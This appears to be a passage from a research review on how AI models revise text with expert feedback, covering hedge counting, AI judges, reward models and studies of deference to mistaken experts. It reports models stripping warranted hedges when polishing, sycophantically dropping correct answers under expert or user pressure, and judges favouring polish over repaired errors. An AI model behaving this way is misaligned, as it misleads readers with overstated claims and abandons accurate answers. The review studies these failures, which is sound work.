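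Qwen3-8B kept closer to a requested length when software told it, at the end of each sentence, how much it had written so far. When it summarised government reports to a set number of words, its average error fell from 61 words to 21. With a target number of sentences, the error fell from 3.8 sentences to 0.6. An expert without such software can avoid the problem by naming what to cut. A model can follow "delete the paragraph about supplements" without counting, whereas "make this 20% shorter" requires it to choose the cuts and estimate their length.

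### Counting hedges

Researchers usually count hedges with a list of words and phrases. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of how AI reviewers respond to the style of research papers, uses lists based on the work of the linguist Ken Hyland. It covers hedges and also boosters, which are words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly". The study reports both per 1,000 words, because a longer text has more room for either:

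Hedge density = 1,000 × hedges ÷ words

Suppose a model expands a 200-word draft to 320 words, and the number of hedges rises from four to six.

| | Draft | Revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 | 320 | +60% |
| Hedges | 4 | 6 | +50% |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 20 | 18.75 | −6% |

The revision has more hedges than the original but slightly fewer per word. It adds 120 words and two hedges, or about 17 hedges per 1,000 added words, which is lower than the original's rate.

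Neither figure shows how the draft's claims changed, which requires comparing the two versions claim by claim. The model may have kept all four original hedges and added two in the new material, or it may have deleted all four and put six hedges on statements that had been firm. The totals would be the same, but in the second case the revision would overstate four claims and understate several others.

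Hedge density can also fall when nobody removes a hedge. In the invented legal example, the guided revision keeps the draft's only hedge but is slightly longer, so the density drops from 19 per 1,000 words to 17. The unguided revision has 53 per 1,000. In texts this short, a single hedge changes the density a lot, so it is better to compare densities across many drafts.

The difference between counts and density affects how to read a comparison of models with therapists. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 845 questions that licensed therapists had answered on a public website. The researchers counted words and hedging expressions such as "possibly" and "it depends". All three models wrote longer answers than the therapists and used more hedges. The paper's effect sizes can be converted into the chance that a randomly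 chosen model answer has more words or hedges than a randomly chosen therapist answer, with ties counted as half.

| Model | Chance of being longer | Chance of having more hedges |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini | 83% | 77% |
| Llama | 98% | 64% |

Wang and colleagues take the higher counts as a sign of more cautious language. That may be true of ChatGPT, but there is reason to doubt it for Llama. Llama's answers were nearly always longer than the therapists', but its lead in hedges was much smaller, so it may well have hedged less per word. The study also compares texts by different writers, not drafts with revisions. It suggests what a model might add when it expands a text freely, but it can't show what effect an expert's comment would have.

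Word lists also miss caution expressed without hedge words. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example of a changed meaning from the self-driving-car study. A student wrote that the technology "is actually here", and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to expand the essay, wrote that bringing the cars into society "presents a complex dual potential". A list containing "may" would flag the student's paragraph, which includes the phrase "this may sound like some futuristic fabrication", but not Gemini's. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the neutral essays by people who relied heavily on a model, because a text can avoid taking a side without using hedge words.

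### How polishing removes hedges

A model asked to make a text more persuasive may remove hedges that belong there. Jha and colleagues tested this with three paragraphs of scientific results, each suitably hedged and accompanied by its data. They asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to make each paragraph more polished and compelling for a leading journal. In a second condition, the models also received rules tying every claim to the evidence. Software counted a revision as having drifted if it added an unsupported number, gained promotional or comparative terms such as "dramatically" or "outperforms", or had fewer hedges than the original.

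| Model and instructions | Revisions | Hedges removed | Promotional or comparative terms added | Revisions that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, polish only | 30 | 96 | 54 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, with rules | 30 | 29 | 0 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2, polish only | 15 | 55 | 2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, with rules | 15 | 11 | 0 | 60% |

Without the rules, the models removed more than three hedges per revision on average. The rules cut the drift rate by about two-fifths, from 100% to between 60% and 63%, though Jha and colleagues describe the drop as roughly half. The number of hedges removed fell further, by 70% for GPT-4o mini and 80% for GPT-5.2. The drift rate doesn't capture all of this improvement because losing one hedge counts the same as losing five.

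The researchers call these results preliminary. They wrote the paragraphs for the test and made up the data, and the 45 revisions per condition came from only three paragraphs, so they are weaker evidence than 45 revisions of different paragraphs would be. Every hedge in the originals was warranted by design, so any loss counted against the model, whereas some hedges in a real draft should be cut. The software also measured only the net loss, so it could miss a revision that moved a hedge from a doubtful claim to a certain one.

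In the peer-review experiment described in the previous section, GPT models criticised a paragraph as a reviewer would, then retracted many of its claims when they revised it. When other GPT models had to make a paragraph compelling, they strengthened its claims in every revision. The models and texts differed, but the direction of the change probably depends heavily on the request. An expert's comments could therefore reduce hedging in a sentence ("this undersells the result") or increase it in the same sentence ("a reviewer will attack this").

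Choosing between revisions could also reduce hedging. In *Style over Substance?*, three AI reviewers consistently gave lower ratings to versions of papers with more hedges, while extra boosters did not reliably help. Someone who generates several revisions and keeps the one an AI judge rates highest may therefore lose warranted hedges, even if the model that wrote the revisions had no tendency to remove them.

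### Warranted and defensive hedges

Adding a hedge improves a text when it makes a claim match the evidence. If a trial tested a drug only on adults under 65, "the drug works" is too broad, and "the drug worked in adults under 65" corrects it. "The drug may work in some cases" is also more cautious, but it is vaguer than the trial's result. A hedge is defensive when it makes a statement harder to attack without describing any real uncertainty.

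Tone is a poor way to tell the two apart, because both sound careful. It is better to find the claim each hedge weakens and look for the reason, which might be a limitation in the source, an exception to a rule or a doubt the expert has expressed. The same check on the unguided revision in the legal example gives the following results.

| Wording | Reason for the hedge | What to do |
|---|---|---|
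| A claim is "generally" subject to a three-year limit | Courts in England can allow some late claims | Keep it, or name the exception |
| The period will "usually" run from the sixteenth birthday | None; the birthday is wrong | Correct the birthday |
| "Exceptions may apply" | True, but the reader can't tell which exceptions | Name the relevant one or delete it |
| Telling the insurer "may not" stop the clock | None; it does not stop the clock | Restore "does not" |

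Only one of the four hedges works as written. The hedge on the wrong birthday is the most dangerous because it makes an error look like a considered judgement. A reader might reasonably assume that someone who wrote "usually" had checked the rule.

*Paper Pilot* offers a more formal version of this check. The system labels each claim as a fact supported by evidence, an inference from evidence, an unverified assumption or a placeholder for missing information. A revision that changes a claim's status must also change its label, so a model can't turn an assumption into a fact unnoticed while improving the style. In principle, the labels would also expose unnecessary hedging, such as a "may" attached to a well-supported fact. A model proposes the labels, but the person responsible for the paper decides whether they are right. Jha and colleagues' polishing test used a shorter set of rules, so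 it doesn't show how well the labels work.

An author may also find an added hedge hard to defend. The people who run LessWrong, a discussion forum, warn in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that models editing a text often add qualifiers that change its meaning in ways the author doesn't endorse, and that these changes are easy to overlook. Their warning, which is based on observation rather than measurement, suggests quickly testing any hedge that appears during revision by asking whether the author could explain what the uncertainty is.

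When measuring how expert feedback affects hedging, it also matters whether the experts requested the hedges. Suppose guided revisions gain five hedges on average and unguided revisions gain four. If the experts requested three of the five, the model added only two unasked, half as many as it added without guidance. Feedback would then have added caution where the experts wanted it and reduced it elsewhere, although the totals alone would suggest that it made the model slightly more defensive.

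Prompt instructions can also add caveats. In the Reddit experiment, both prompts told GPT-5 to include a safety warning, such as advice not to change medication without consulting the prescriber, in certain circumstances. Anyone counting the caveats in those revisions would have to separate these warnings from the caveats that the experts requested and those that GPT-5 added on its own.

Experts can make that separation easier by explaining why they want more caution. "Be more careful here" doesn't specify what is uncertain, so the model may weaken the whole paragraph. "The trial had nobody over 65, so limit this claim to younger adults" identifies the uncertainty and the claim it affects. A reviewer can then check whether the model made the requested change and whether it weakened anything else.

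## Do readers and AI judges prefer the guided revision?

Neither readers nor AI judges reliably prefer the guided revision. AI judges often choose the unguided one, sometimes even when only the guided one has fixed the error. Human ratings are mixed. In Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 study, guided summaries beat the draft slightly more often than unguided ones did, while raters in the Reddit experiment mostly preferred the unguided advice. Most other human ratings are from related comparisons, such as a model's edits against an expert's own.

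### What the AI judge chose

Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked which faults each revision had fixed. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the guided and unguided revisions or declare a tie. They gave it the conversation and both revisions, with the revisions in random order, but not the feedback. Its instructions were to consider accuracy, helpfulness, clarity and tone.

The table gives its choices for all pairs, then for the pairs in which only the guided revision fixed the fault. The remaining verdicts were ties.

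| Reviser and cases | All pairs: chose guided | All pairs: chose unguided | Only guided fixed it: chose guided | Only guided fixed it: chose unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 27.2% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 51.2% | 34.3% | 80.8% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 32.5% | 55.4% | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 35.0% | 51.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% |

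Gemini 3 Flash's guided revisions fixed more of the planted errors, yet the judge chose them less often. Much of that preference may be legitimate. The guided revision alone fixed the planted error in only 205 of the 2,000 pairs. In about 95% of the other 1,795 pairs, both revisions fixed it, so the judge could reward other improvements in the unguided revision. The judge chose the unguided revision in about 38% of these 1,795 pairs and the guided one in 24%, which accounts for the unguided revisions' entire lead. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that such choices needn't be mistakes.

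The 205 pairs are different because one revision in each pair still contained a known error and the other didn't. Excluding ties, the judge picked the revision without the error 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

The result for real complaints looks worse, but it is harder to interpret. The judge chose Gemini's guided revision in 34% of the pairs where only that revision had addressed the complaint, and in about 32% of the rest. Addressing the complaint therefore made almost no difference to the judge's choice. The judge may have overlooked the repairs. But the verdicts on which revisions had addressed a real complaint were unreliable, so some of the revisions counted as repairs may not have addressed it. The 34% figure therefore doesn't show that the judge erred in the other two-thirds of cases.

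### Why a judge misses a repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose that a model has trouble judging what it has trouble fixing. If Gemini 3 Flash misses a reversed condition when revising an answer, a judge of similar ability will probably miss it too and choose between the revisions on other grounds.

They tested this on Qwen's revisions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, using pairs in which only the guided revision had fixed the error. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment. A stronger judge also helped with pairs from Qwen, the weaker reviser. Qwen judged its own pairs correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Gemini 3 Flash's pairs, the stronger judge made almost no difference (54.6% against 54.4%).

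These results fit the explanation that the reviser and judge share a blind spot, but they also fit a simpler one. Some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so the reviser and judge can both miss them without sharing a particular blind spot. A capable judge from another company could help separate the two explanations, because it would also find these errors hard to spot but might not have the same blind spot.

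Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the judge's failures. When the judge compared each original answer with its spoiled version, it preferred the original 97–99% of the time, failing fewer than 50 times across all the spoiled answers. By contrast, it failed to pick the correct revision in 93 of the 205 pairs. Even if all the failures on spoiled answers involved the same errors as these 93, the judge could detect about half of the 93 faults when the rest of the text was identical. It missed them when the two versions also differed in wording and layout, much as the judges in Kaliutau's experiment missed changes of meaning in reworded passages.

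Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge rewards polished style when it can't detect the error. Their best evidence comes from giving Gemini's failed unguided revisions a second round of revision. The judge preferred a second round with feedback to no second round by 51.0% to 37.6%, but it preferred a second round without feedback to one with feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the revision with feedback repaired the error, the judge chose the repaired version just 34.2% of the time. A preference for polish would produce this pattern, but the explanation remains a plausible guess because the researchers did not vary style while holding content fixed or report the lengths of the revisions.

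Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* that models which reason before answering judge better than other models but are still biased.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues have no human preferences to compare with the AI judge's because they found the task too hard for people. In a small trial, the answers were so long that annotators struggled to keep track of fine details, and the topics required expertise in too many fields. The data show that the judge overlooked known errors, but not whether people would have noticed them.

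When an error is already known, a simple remedy is to give the AI judge a description of the fix. Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably checked repairs of planted errors when it had such a description.

### Is the feedback just noise?

A researcher who looked only at preferences could easily conclude that the feedback was worthless, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) came close to that view in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, then asked a stronger model to answer the request again. They gave the model the original answer and the complaint in one version, and only the request in the other. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, then compared the results, sometimes with the complaint in view and sometimes without it.

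| Comparison | First answer won, scorer saw the complaint | First answer won, scorer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model with complaint, against strong model from scratch | 48% | 19% |
| Strong model with complaint, against the original answer | 89% | 61% |
| Strong model from scratch, against the original answer | 81% | 86% |
| Original model's reply to the complaint, against its original answer | 58% | 25% |

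Answers written with the user's complaint in view did much worse than answers written from scratch when the scorer hadn't seen the complaint, but about as well when it had. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a scorer that sees only the first request has no reason to prefer an answer that meets a wish the user expressed later.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite this study as an example of the evaluation problem they describe. The rise from 19% to 48% supports their point, but the 48% figure is still a problem for the view that feedback is valuable, because even a scorer who had read the complaint saw no advantage in the revision over a fresh answer from a strong model that hadn't been given the complaint.

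The two studies also use different baselines. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' unguided model revised the same faulty draft as the guided one. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, only the model that saw the complaint had to work from the weaker model's answer, and Ning and colleagues' experiments suggest that a weak draft can limit how well a strong model does. The complaint may therefore have helped while the draft did harm. Having the strong model revise the weaker model's answer without seeing the complaint would have separated the two effects.

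Liu and colleagues had other reasons to call user feedback noisy. Training models on it improved their performance on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Praise was also unreliable, since users in one of their two collections of conversations often praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Experts' comments should suffer less from these problems than those of ordinary users, who have no duty to be right. But an AI judge could just as easily overlook a repair prompted by an expert's comment.

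### How professional writers rank edits

Professional writers can at least spot the faults in prose that other professionals complain about. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The writers marked phrases that needed work, labelled the problem (a cliché or needless explanation, for instance) and rewrote the phrases.

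Models then edited some of the same drafts. In half the cases the model edited phrases a writer had marked, and in the other half it found the phrases to edit itself. Twelve of the writers ranked the draft, the writer's edit and the model's edit without knowing which was which. Nobody ranked a paragraph they had edited or seen before. The figures are average ranks over 600 rankings, where 1 is best and 3 is worst.

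| Text | Model found the phrases | Writer found the phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2.55 | 2.47 |
| Model's edit | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Writer's edit | 1.47 | 1.53 |

The writers ranked a colleague's edit first 65% of the time and the unedited draft last 60% of the time. The model's edits ranked between the two and were no better when a writer had marked the problem phrases. From this, Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in rewriting the phrases rather than in finding them.

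Another possible reason is that one writer's markings were little better than a model's as a guide to what a different writer would dislike. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, their marked phrases overlapped with a score of only 0.57, where 1 is complete agreement. The best models scored 0.46 against the writers.

The models' rewriting instructions included 25 examples of writers' edits for each type of problem, so both kinds of model edit drew on expert knowledge. The writer supplied only a location and a label, so the experiment can't show what a full explanation would have added. It is better evidence about direct editing by writers, which these raters clearly preferred to a model's rewriting.

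The examples suggest this is because the models were good at simplifying overwrought sentences but poor at supplying detail. In one paragraph, a woman kept awake by noise grows strangely calm. The writer added the thought that somebody else must be awake too, while the model added a repetitive thumping that lulled her into a trance.

The raters came from the group that had done the editing and had worked with the same list of faults, so they could hardly avoid looking for those faults when they ranked the texts. Other readers might mind clichés much less.

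### Expert edits as a scoring system

In a follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on the writers' edits. They paired each draft with its edited version and treated the edited version as the one a professional considered better. They then compared the model with general-purpose AI judges on 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections.

| Judge | Drafts and their edits | Award-winning authors and student imitations | Ordinary users' choices | All five collections |
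|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on edits | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 39.8% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

When comparing drafts with their edits, the general-purpose judges did worse than chance, tending to prefer the versions that professional writers rejected. In one case, a model preferred an AI-written paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature.

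The trained reward model's overall score overstates how well it judges writing. The model was almost perfect on a dataset that paired human writing with AI imitations, but so was a commercial detector of AI text, which doesn't measure writing quality. The reward model was trained on expert edits, and it predicted ordinary users' preferences no better than chance. Those preferences are noisy and no judge predicted them well, but o3 did better than the reward model. Experts and the public may value different things in writing.

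The reward model was useful for choosing between revisions. The researchers generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where lower is better. The random edit was therefore only slightly better than the draft, and choosing the highest-scoring edit instead improved the average rank by about three times as much again.

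Writers also agreed with the model more often when its scores for two texts were further apart. When the scores were within half a point on its ten-point scale, a writer agreed with its choice only 55% of the time, so a small lead is weak evidence of which text a writer would prefer. Agreement rose to 80% when the gap was above three points.

### When readers prefer the model to the expert

Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, can prefer a model's edits to an expert's even when the model has done more than it should. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied Wikipedia's rule that articles must take a neutral point of view. They collected biased passages that a Wikipedia editor had corrected, and had GPT-4 correct the same passages using the site's guidelines, either directly or after writing a critique. No expert commented on the passages, so the guidance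 came from written rules.

The editors' corrections added or removed an average of 3.8 words, compared with 13.9 for GPT-4 across all versions of the instructions. GPT-4 added more words than it removed, whereas the editors did the opposite. In one passage, the editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 deleted it and made many other changes.

The researchers then showed 147 crowdworkers the biased passage with both corrections, in random order and without saying who had written them. They used only the versions for which GPT-4 had been told to change no more than necessary.

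| | Direct revision | Revision after self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4's version as more neutral | 70% | 69% |
| Chose GPT-4's version as more fluent | 65% | 57% |

People still preferred GPT-4's version on neutrality in a pilot that let them call the two versions equal, which they did 21% of the time. Writing a critique first had no apparent benefit. GPT-4 made more changes as a result, and its advantage in fluency was smaller.

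Ashkinaze and colleagues think that stylistic changes may have swayed the crowdworkers, but the experts weren't always right. Where a passage had a clinic that "can treat" various conditions with herbal medicine, the Wikipedia editor wrote "treats", which is a stronger claim. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one of its versions, so the crowdworkers had a good reason to prefer the model there. In another passage, though, GPT-4 replaced the biased description of a photographer as "noted" with a longer phrase that was just as biased.

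The extra changes also make more work for Wikipedia editors, which the ratings don't measure. Crowdworkers see a finished passage, but an editor has to check each addition for invented facts and decide whether it belongs in the article. When asked about information unrelated to neutrality, the crowdworkers reported additions in 27% of GPT-4's direct revisions and 28% of the editors' corrections, so they did not see the extra wording as extra content.

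An AI judge could not have replaced these readers. In a separate test, GPT-4 and two other models could barely tell biased passages from corrected ones, even though people liked the corrections one of them wrote. They were right 58% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%.

### When specialists see nothing new

Specialists look for something different when they read. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) compares two ways of having a model analyse a collection of documents. One uses a single prompt, and the other takes the model through steps such as uncovering hidden assumptions, looking for what is absent and challenging its own conclusions. The 758 documents came from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

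AI judges from three developers all scored the structured analyses higher, by 7.6% to 32.0%. The scoring criteria did not cause this preference, since models from two families picked the structured analysis 96.2% of the time when asked to choose the better one without any criteria.

Four experts in these fields also compared the analyses without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The uncovered assumptions had impressed the judges most, but the experts who preferred the simple version thought everyone in the field already knew them.

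Four people are too few to establish what experts in general prefer, and these were new analyses rather than revisions. Still, the disagreement is relevant to unguided revision, which often spells out what a draft left implicit. An AI judge or a newcomer may find the result more thorough, while a specialist may see the same draft with obvious points added. The newcomer isn't wrong if the text is meant for newcomers.

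### Using the judge as a critic

A judge doesn't have to choose between finished texts. It can also say what is wrong with one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this on medical and scientific questions, with two small models writing the answers and two larger ones acting as judges:

1. The judge reads the answer and a rubric, and picks one to three broad kinds of improvement from a list of eight, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question.
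2. In a separate call, the judge sees the answer and those broad hints, but no longer has the rubric, and writes specific feedback.
3. The original model revises its answer once, using the feedback.
4. A different model grades the revision against the rubric.

This keeps most of the marking scheme out of the feedback, whereas Lee and colleagues turned failed checklist items into instructions. Scores rose by between 1.1 and 22.8 points out of 100 in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. The grader belonged to the same model family as one of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but that doesn't explain the result, because feedback from the other judge, a Qwen model, always produced the larger gain.

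However, the experiment compared the guided revision only with the draft, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback or whether a doctor would agree that the answers had improved.

A judge's accuracy was an imperfect guide to its usefulness. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used judges' scores to train models. Marks from 0 to 10 produced better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the marks weren't consistently more accurate. A judge that chooses poorly between two good revisions could still give decent criticism, so researchers should test the two abilities separately.

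### How to set up a fair comparison

A fair comparison starts with an expert listing the faults in each draft before it is revised. A marker then checks both revisions against this list before judging which is better. The marker can be a model if it has a description of each fault, though it should check one fault at a time. When Zhang and colleagues had judges assess a whole rubric at once, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the smaller judge became more lenient. The marker should also check a sample of passages that were right in the draft, since a revision may have spoiled them.

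Researchers can then report preferences separately for pairs where both revisions fixed the fault, only one did, or neither did. An average over all the pairs would mix preferences that mean different things. Preferring the unguided revision may be reasonable when both revisions fixed the fault, but it is a reason to doubt the rater's judgment when only the guided revision fixed a serious one.

This requires many drafts, because only about one in ten of Gemini's pairs had a planted error that feedback alone had fixed. At that rate, a study with 200 drafts would yield about 20 informative pairs, too few to conclude much about the judge. Stronger models will yield even fewer unless the planted errors are harder.

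Length comes next. If the two revisions differ in length even under the same limit, a simple model can estimate how much that matters. Let P be the chance that a rater chooses the guided revision, and let G and U be the numbers of words in the guided and unguided revisions:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × ln(G / U)

The last term is zero when the two texts are equally long, so a measures the preference at equal length, while b measures how strongly raters favour the longer text. Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 1 (invented figures), and guided revisions are half as long. Raters would choose the guided revisions 43% of the time, compared with 60% if the lengths were equal.

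Adjusting for length has limits. If one kind of revision is always much longer, as in the Reddit experiment, there are no pairs to show which kind raters would choose at similar lengths. Extra words also sometimes contain what the reader needed, and correcting for them then unfairly penalizes the longer revision.

Raters should see the two revisions in random order, without knowing which one was guided by feedback. An AI judge can compare each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changes, the pair counts as a tie. The expert who wrote the feedback should not rate the results, because they will recognise the revision that corrects the problems they pointed out.

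Other experts should rate the content, and they will probably do this better by comparing two texts than by filling in a score sheet. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed AI-written legal work that the researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality, either by scoring it against a rubric or by choosing between two documents. The choices matched the intended order much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They also took less than half the time.

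Yang and colleagues varied the quality of whole documents, whereas a single reversed condition can be missed in a long answer. This may explain why people had more trouble choosing between Don-Yehiya and colleagues' revisions. Pairwise choices are suited to comparing overall quality, and a list of known faults is suited to checking for specific errors. Even the lawyers' individual choices matched the intended order only about two-thirds of the time, and the high correlation came from combining roughly 50 choices for each task.

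Ordinary readers should rate clarity, preferably by using the text. In the invented legal example, a researcher could show each reader one version and ask when the deadline falls. If most readers of the guided revision answer "when I turn twenty-one", it is clear. The unguided revision might do just as well even though it gives the wrong deadline, so the check for known faults has to come first.

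## Can expert feedback make a good answer worse?

Expert feedback can make a good answer worse. The best-documented risk is a mistaken comment, because models often give up a correct answer when told an expert disagrees. Feedback can also be too vague to help, or it can replace a good passage with the expert's weaker one. The risk grows as models improve, because more of their drafts are already right.

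### When the expert is wrong

Suppose the draft in the invented legal example had correctly used "eighteenth birthday", and a solicitor trained in Scotland had changed it to "sixteenth". If the model accepted the change, its answer would lead someone with a valid claim to believe that the deadline had passed.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested how often models follow a mistaken expert. They asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, then repeated each question with an added sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was wrong. The table shows how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to X.

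| Model | Subject expert | Most people | Another AI assistant | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% |

Overall, models switched answers 41.1% of the time when the sentence cited an expert and 12.5% of the time when it cited a majority, although both sentences gave the same wrong option.

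Deferring to an expert was reasonable in itself, since the models got only about half of the questions right unaided and 85% right when the expert's choice was correct. But they also followed experts who were wrong. The test was harsher than most real use because the models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't reason first. On the other hand, an expert's critique usually gives reasons, while these questions included only the expert's claim.

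A wrong comment is much more persuasive when it comes with reasons. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model saw its own earlier answer together with advice, much as a reviser sees a draft together with a critique. The model abandoned 1.9% of its correct answers when the advice was wrong and gave no reasons, and 20.5% when the wrong advice included a false justification.

A model can abandon a correct answer under pressure even when the prompt contains good evidence for it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models had all the evidence they needed to answer a question, but a user insisted on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nemotron and by 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Of the 468 questions that gpt-oss had answered correctly without this pressure, it no longer answered 67 correctly. It adopted the user's answer in only 19 of these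 cases and declined to answer in 34. Ravikiran and Vohra counted only switches to the expert's option, so their figures may understate the damage.

Very small models respond worst to objections. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about 42% of the time when someone objected, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% to 14% of the time. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that this gap shrank as models got larger, and that the two rates were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Equal rates still lower overall accuracy if more than half of the first answers were right.

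The risk also depends on the subject. In *Who Flips?* (2026), plausible arguments for wrong answers led models to change their answers more often in law, security studies and moral disputes than in mathematics. A model can check a calculation more easily than a solicitor's claim about local court practice.

Solving the problem again may partly protect stronger models from misleading feedback. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students who had misunderstood something. The stronger ones tended to reach the correct answer even when the feedback addressed a different misunderstanding. However, a model that solves the problem again doesn't learn much from the feedback.

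### Mistakes in the experts' own solutions

This compliance matters more if experts are often wrong, and recent work in physics suggests that they are wrong on hard questions more often than one might expect. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50.

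The researchers initially thought Astra had failed several more. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' original solutions, and all of Astra's disputed answers were right. Nobody sent Astra a critique, so the study doesn't show how it would have responded. But if the specialists had written critiques based on their original solutions and Astra had complied, it would have corrected at most one answer and spoiled several.

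The same specialists could have helped weaker models a lot. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, GLM used formulas for a five-dimensional space on a four-dimensional problem. Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback would substantially raise the accuracy of even the weakest models, though they didn't test this.

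Faulty marking schemes are a related problem, since people and software can both turn them into feedback. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine questions from six physics tests. On four of the tests, they looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. There were 250 of these:

| What the physicists found | Questions |
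|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference solution | 143 |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 |
| Genuine error by the model | 12 |

In one case, the reference solution gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18, and the model gave P/(3√6). The expressions are equal, but the marking software gave the model no credit. A comment generated from that verdict would have told the model to fix a correct answer.

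Choosing questions that the model always failed was bound to turn up many with faulty solutions, because a good model is marked wrong on every attempt at such a question. These figures therefore don't mean that experts' objections are wrong 95% of the time. The result does show that when a strong model repeatedly disagrees with the answer key, the key is worth checking.

### When the feedback is vague or poor

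Feedback can make a good answer worse even when it doesn't propose a false correction. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model by telling it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. Three versions of the model abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. At those rates, telling the model that every answer was wrong would raise accuracy only if roughly 80% or more of the answers were wrong.

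A bare "you are wrong" did help on average in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, where nearly every draft was faulty.

Poor feedback may also be longer and sound perfectly reasonable. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, compared good and bad comments on student essays. No expert wrote the comments. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote eight for each aspect of an essay, such as word choice or organisation, and a set of small trained models scored them on three qualities:

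- Specificity is whether the comment refers to particular parts of the essay.
- Helpfulness is whether it suggests changes that the writer could make.
- Validity is whether its diagnosis fits the marking criteria.

The researchers kept the highest- and lowest-scoring comments, and a very small model, Qwen2-1.5B, revised the essays using one set or the other. Three education experts compared 300 pairs of revised essays and preferred the version made with the better comments in 70.3% of them. They also rated the comments' usefulness for revision on a five-point scale, where the better comments averaged 4.67 and the worse ones 1.30.

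That is a large difference in usefulness, yet the experts still preferred the essay revised with the worse comments about three times in ten. The small model may not have been able to follow good advice, and the experts' tastes will have varied. They also didn't compare the revisions with the original essays, so their preferences show that poor feedback is worse than good feedback, but not that it is worse than none.

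It can be hard to tell good comments from bad ones. When GPT-5.1 chose the best and worst comments, the ones it chose as best didn't consistently lead to larger gains in the essays' automatic scores. Using a general-purpose model to screen comments before they reach the reviser may therefore do little to keep out the bad ones.

### When the draft was already better

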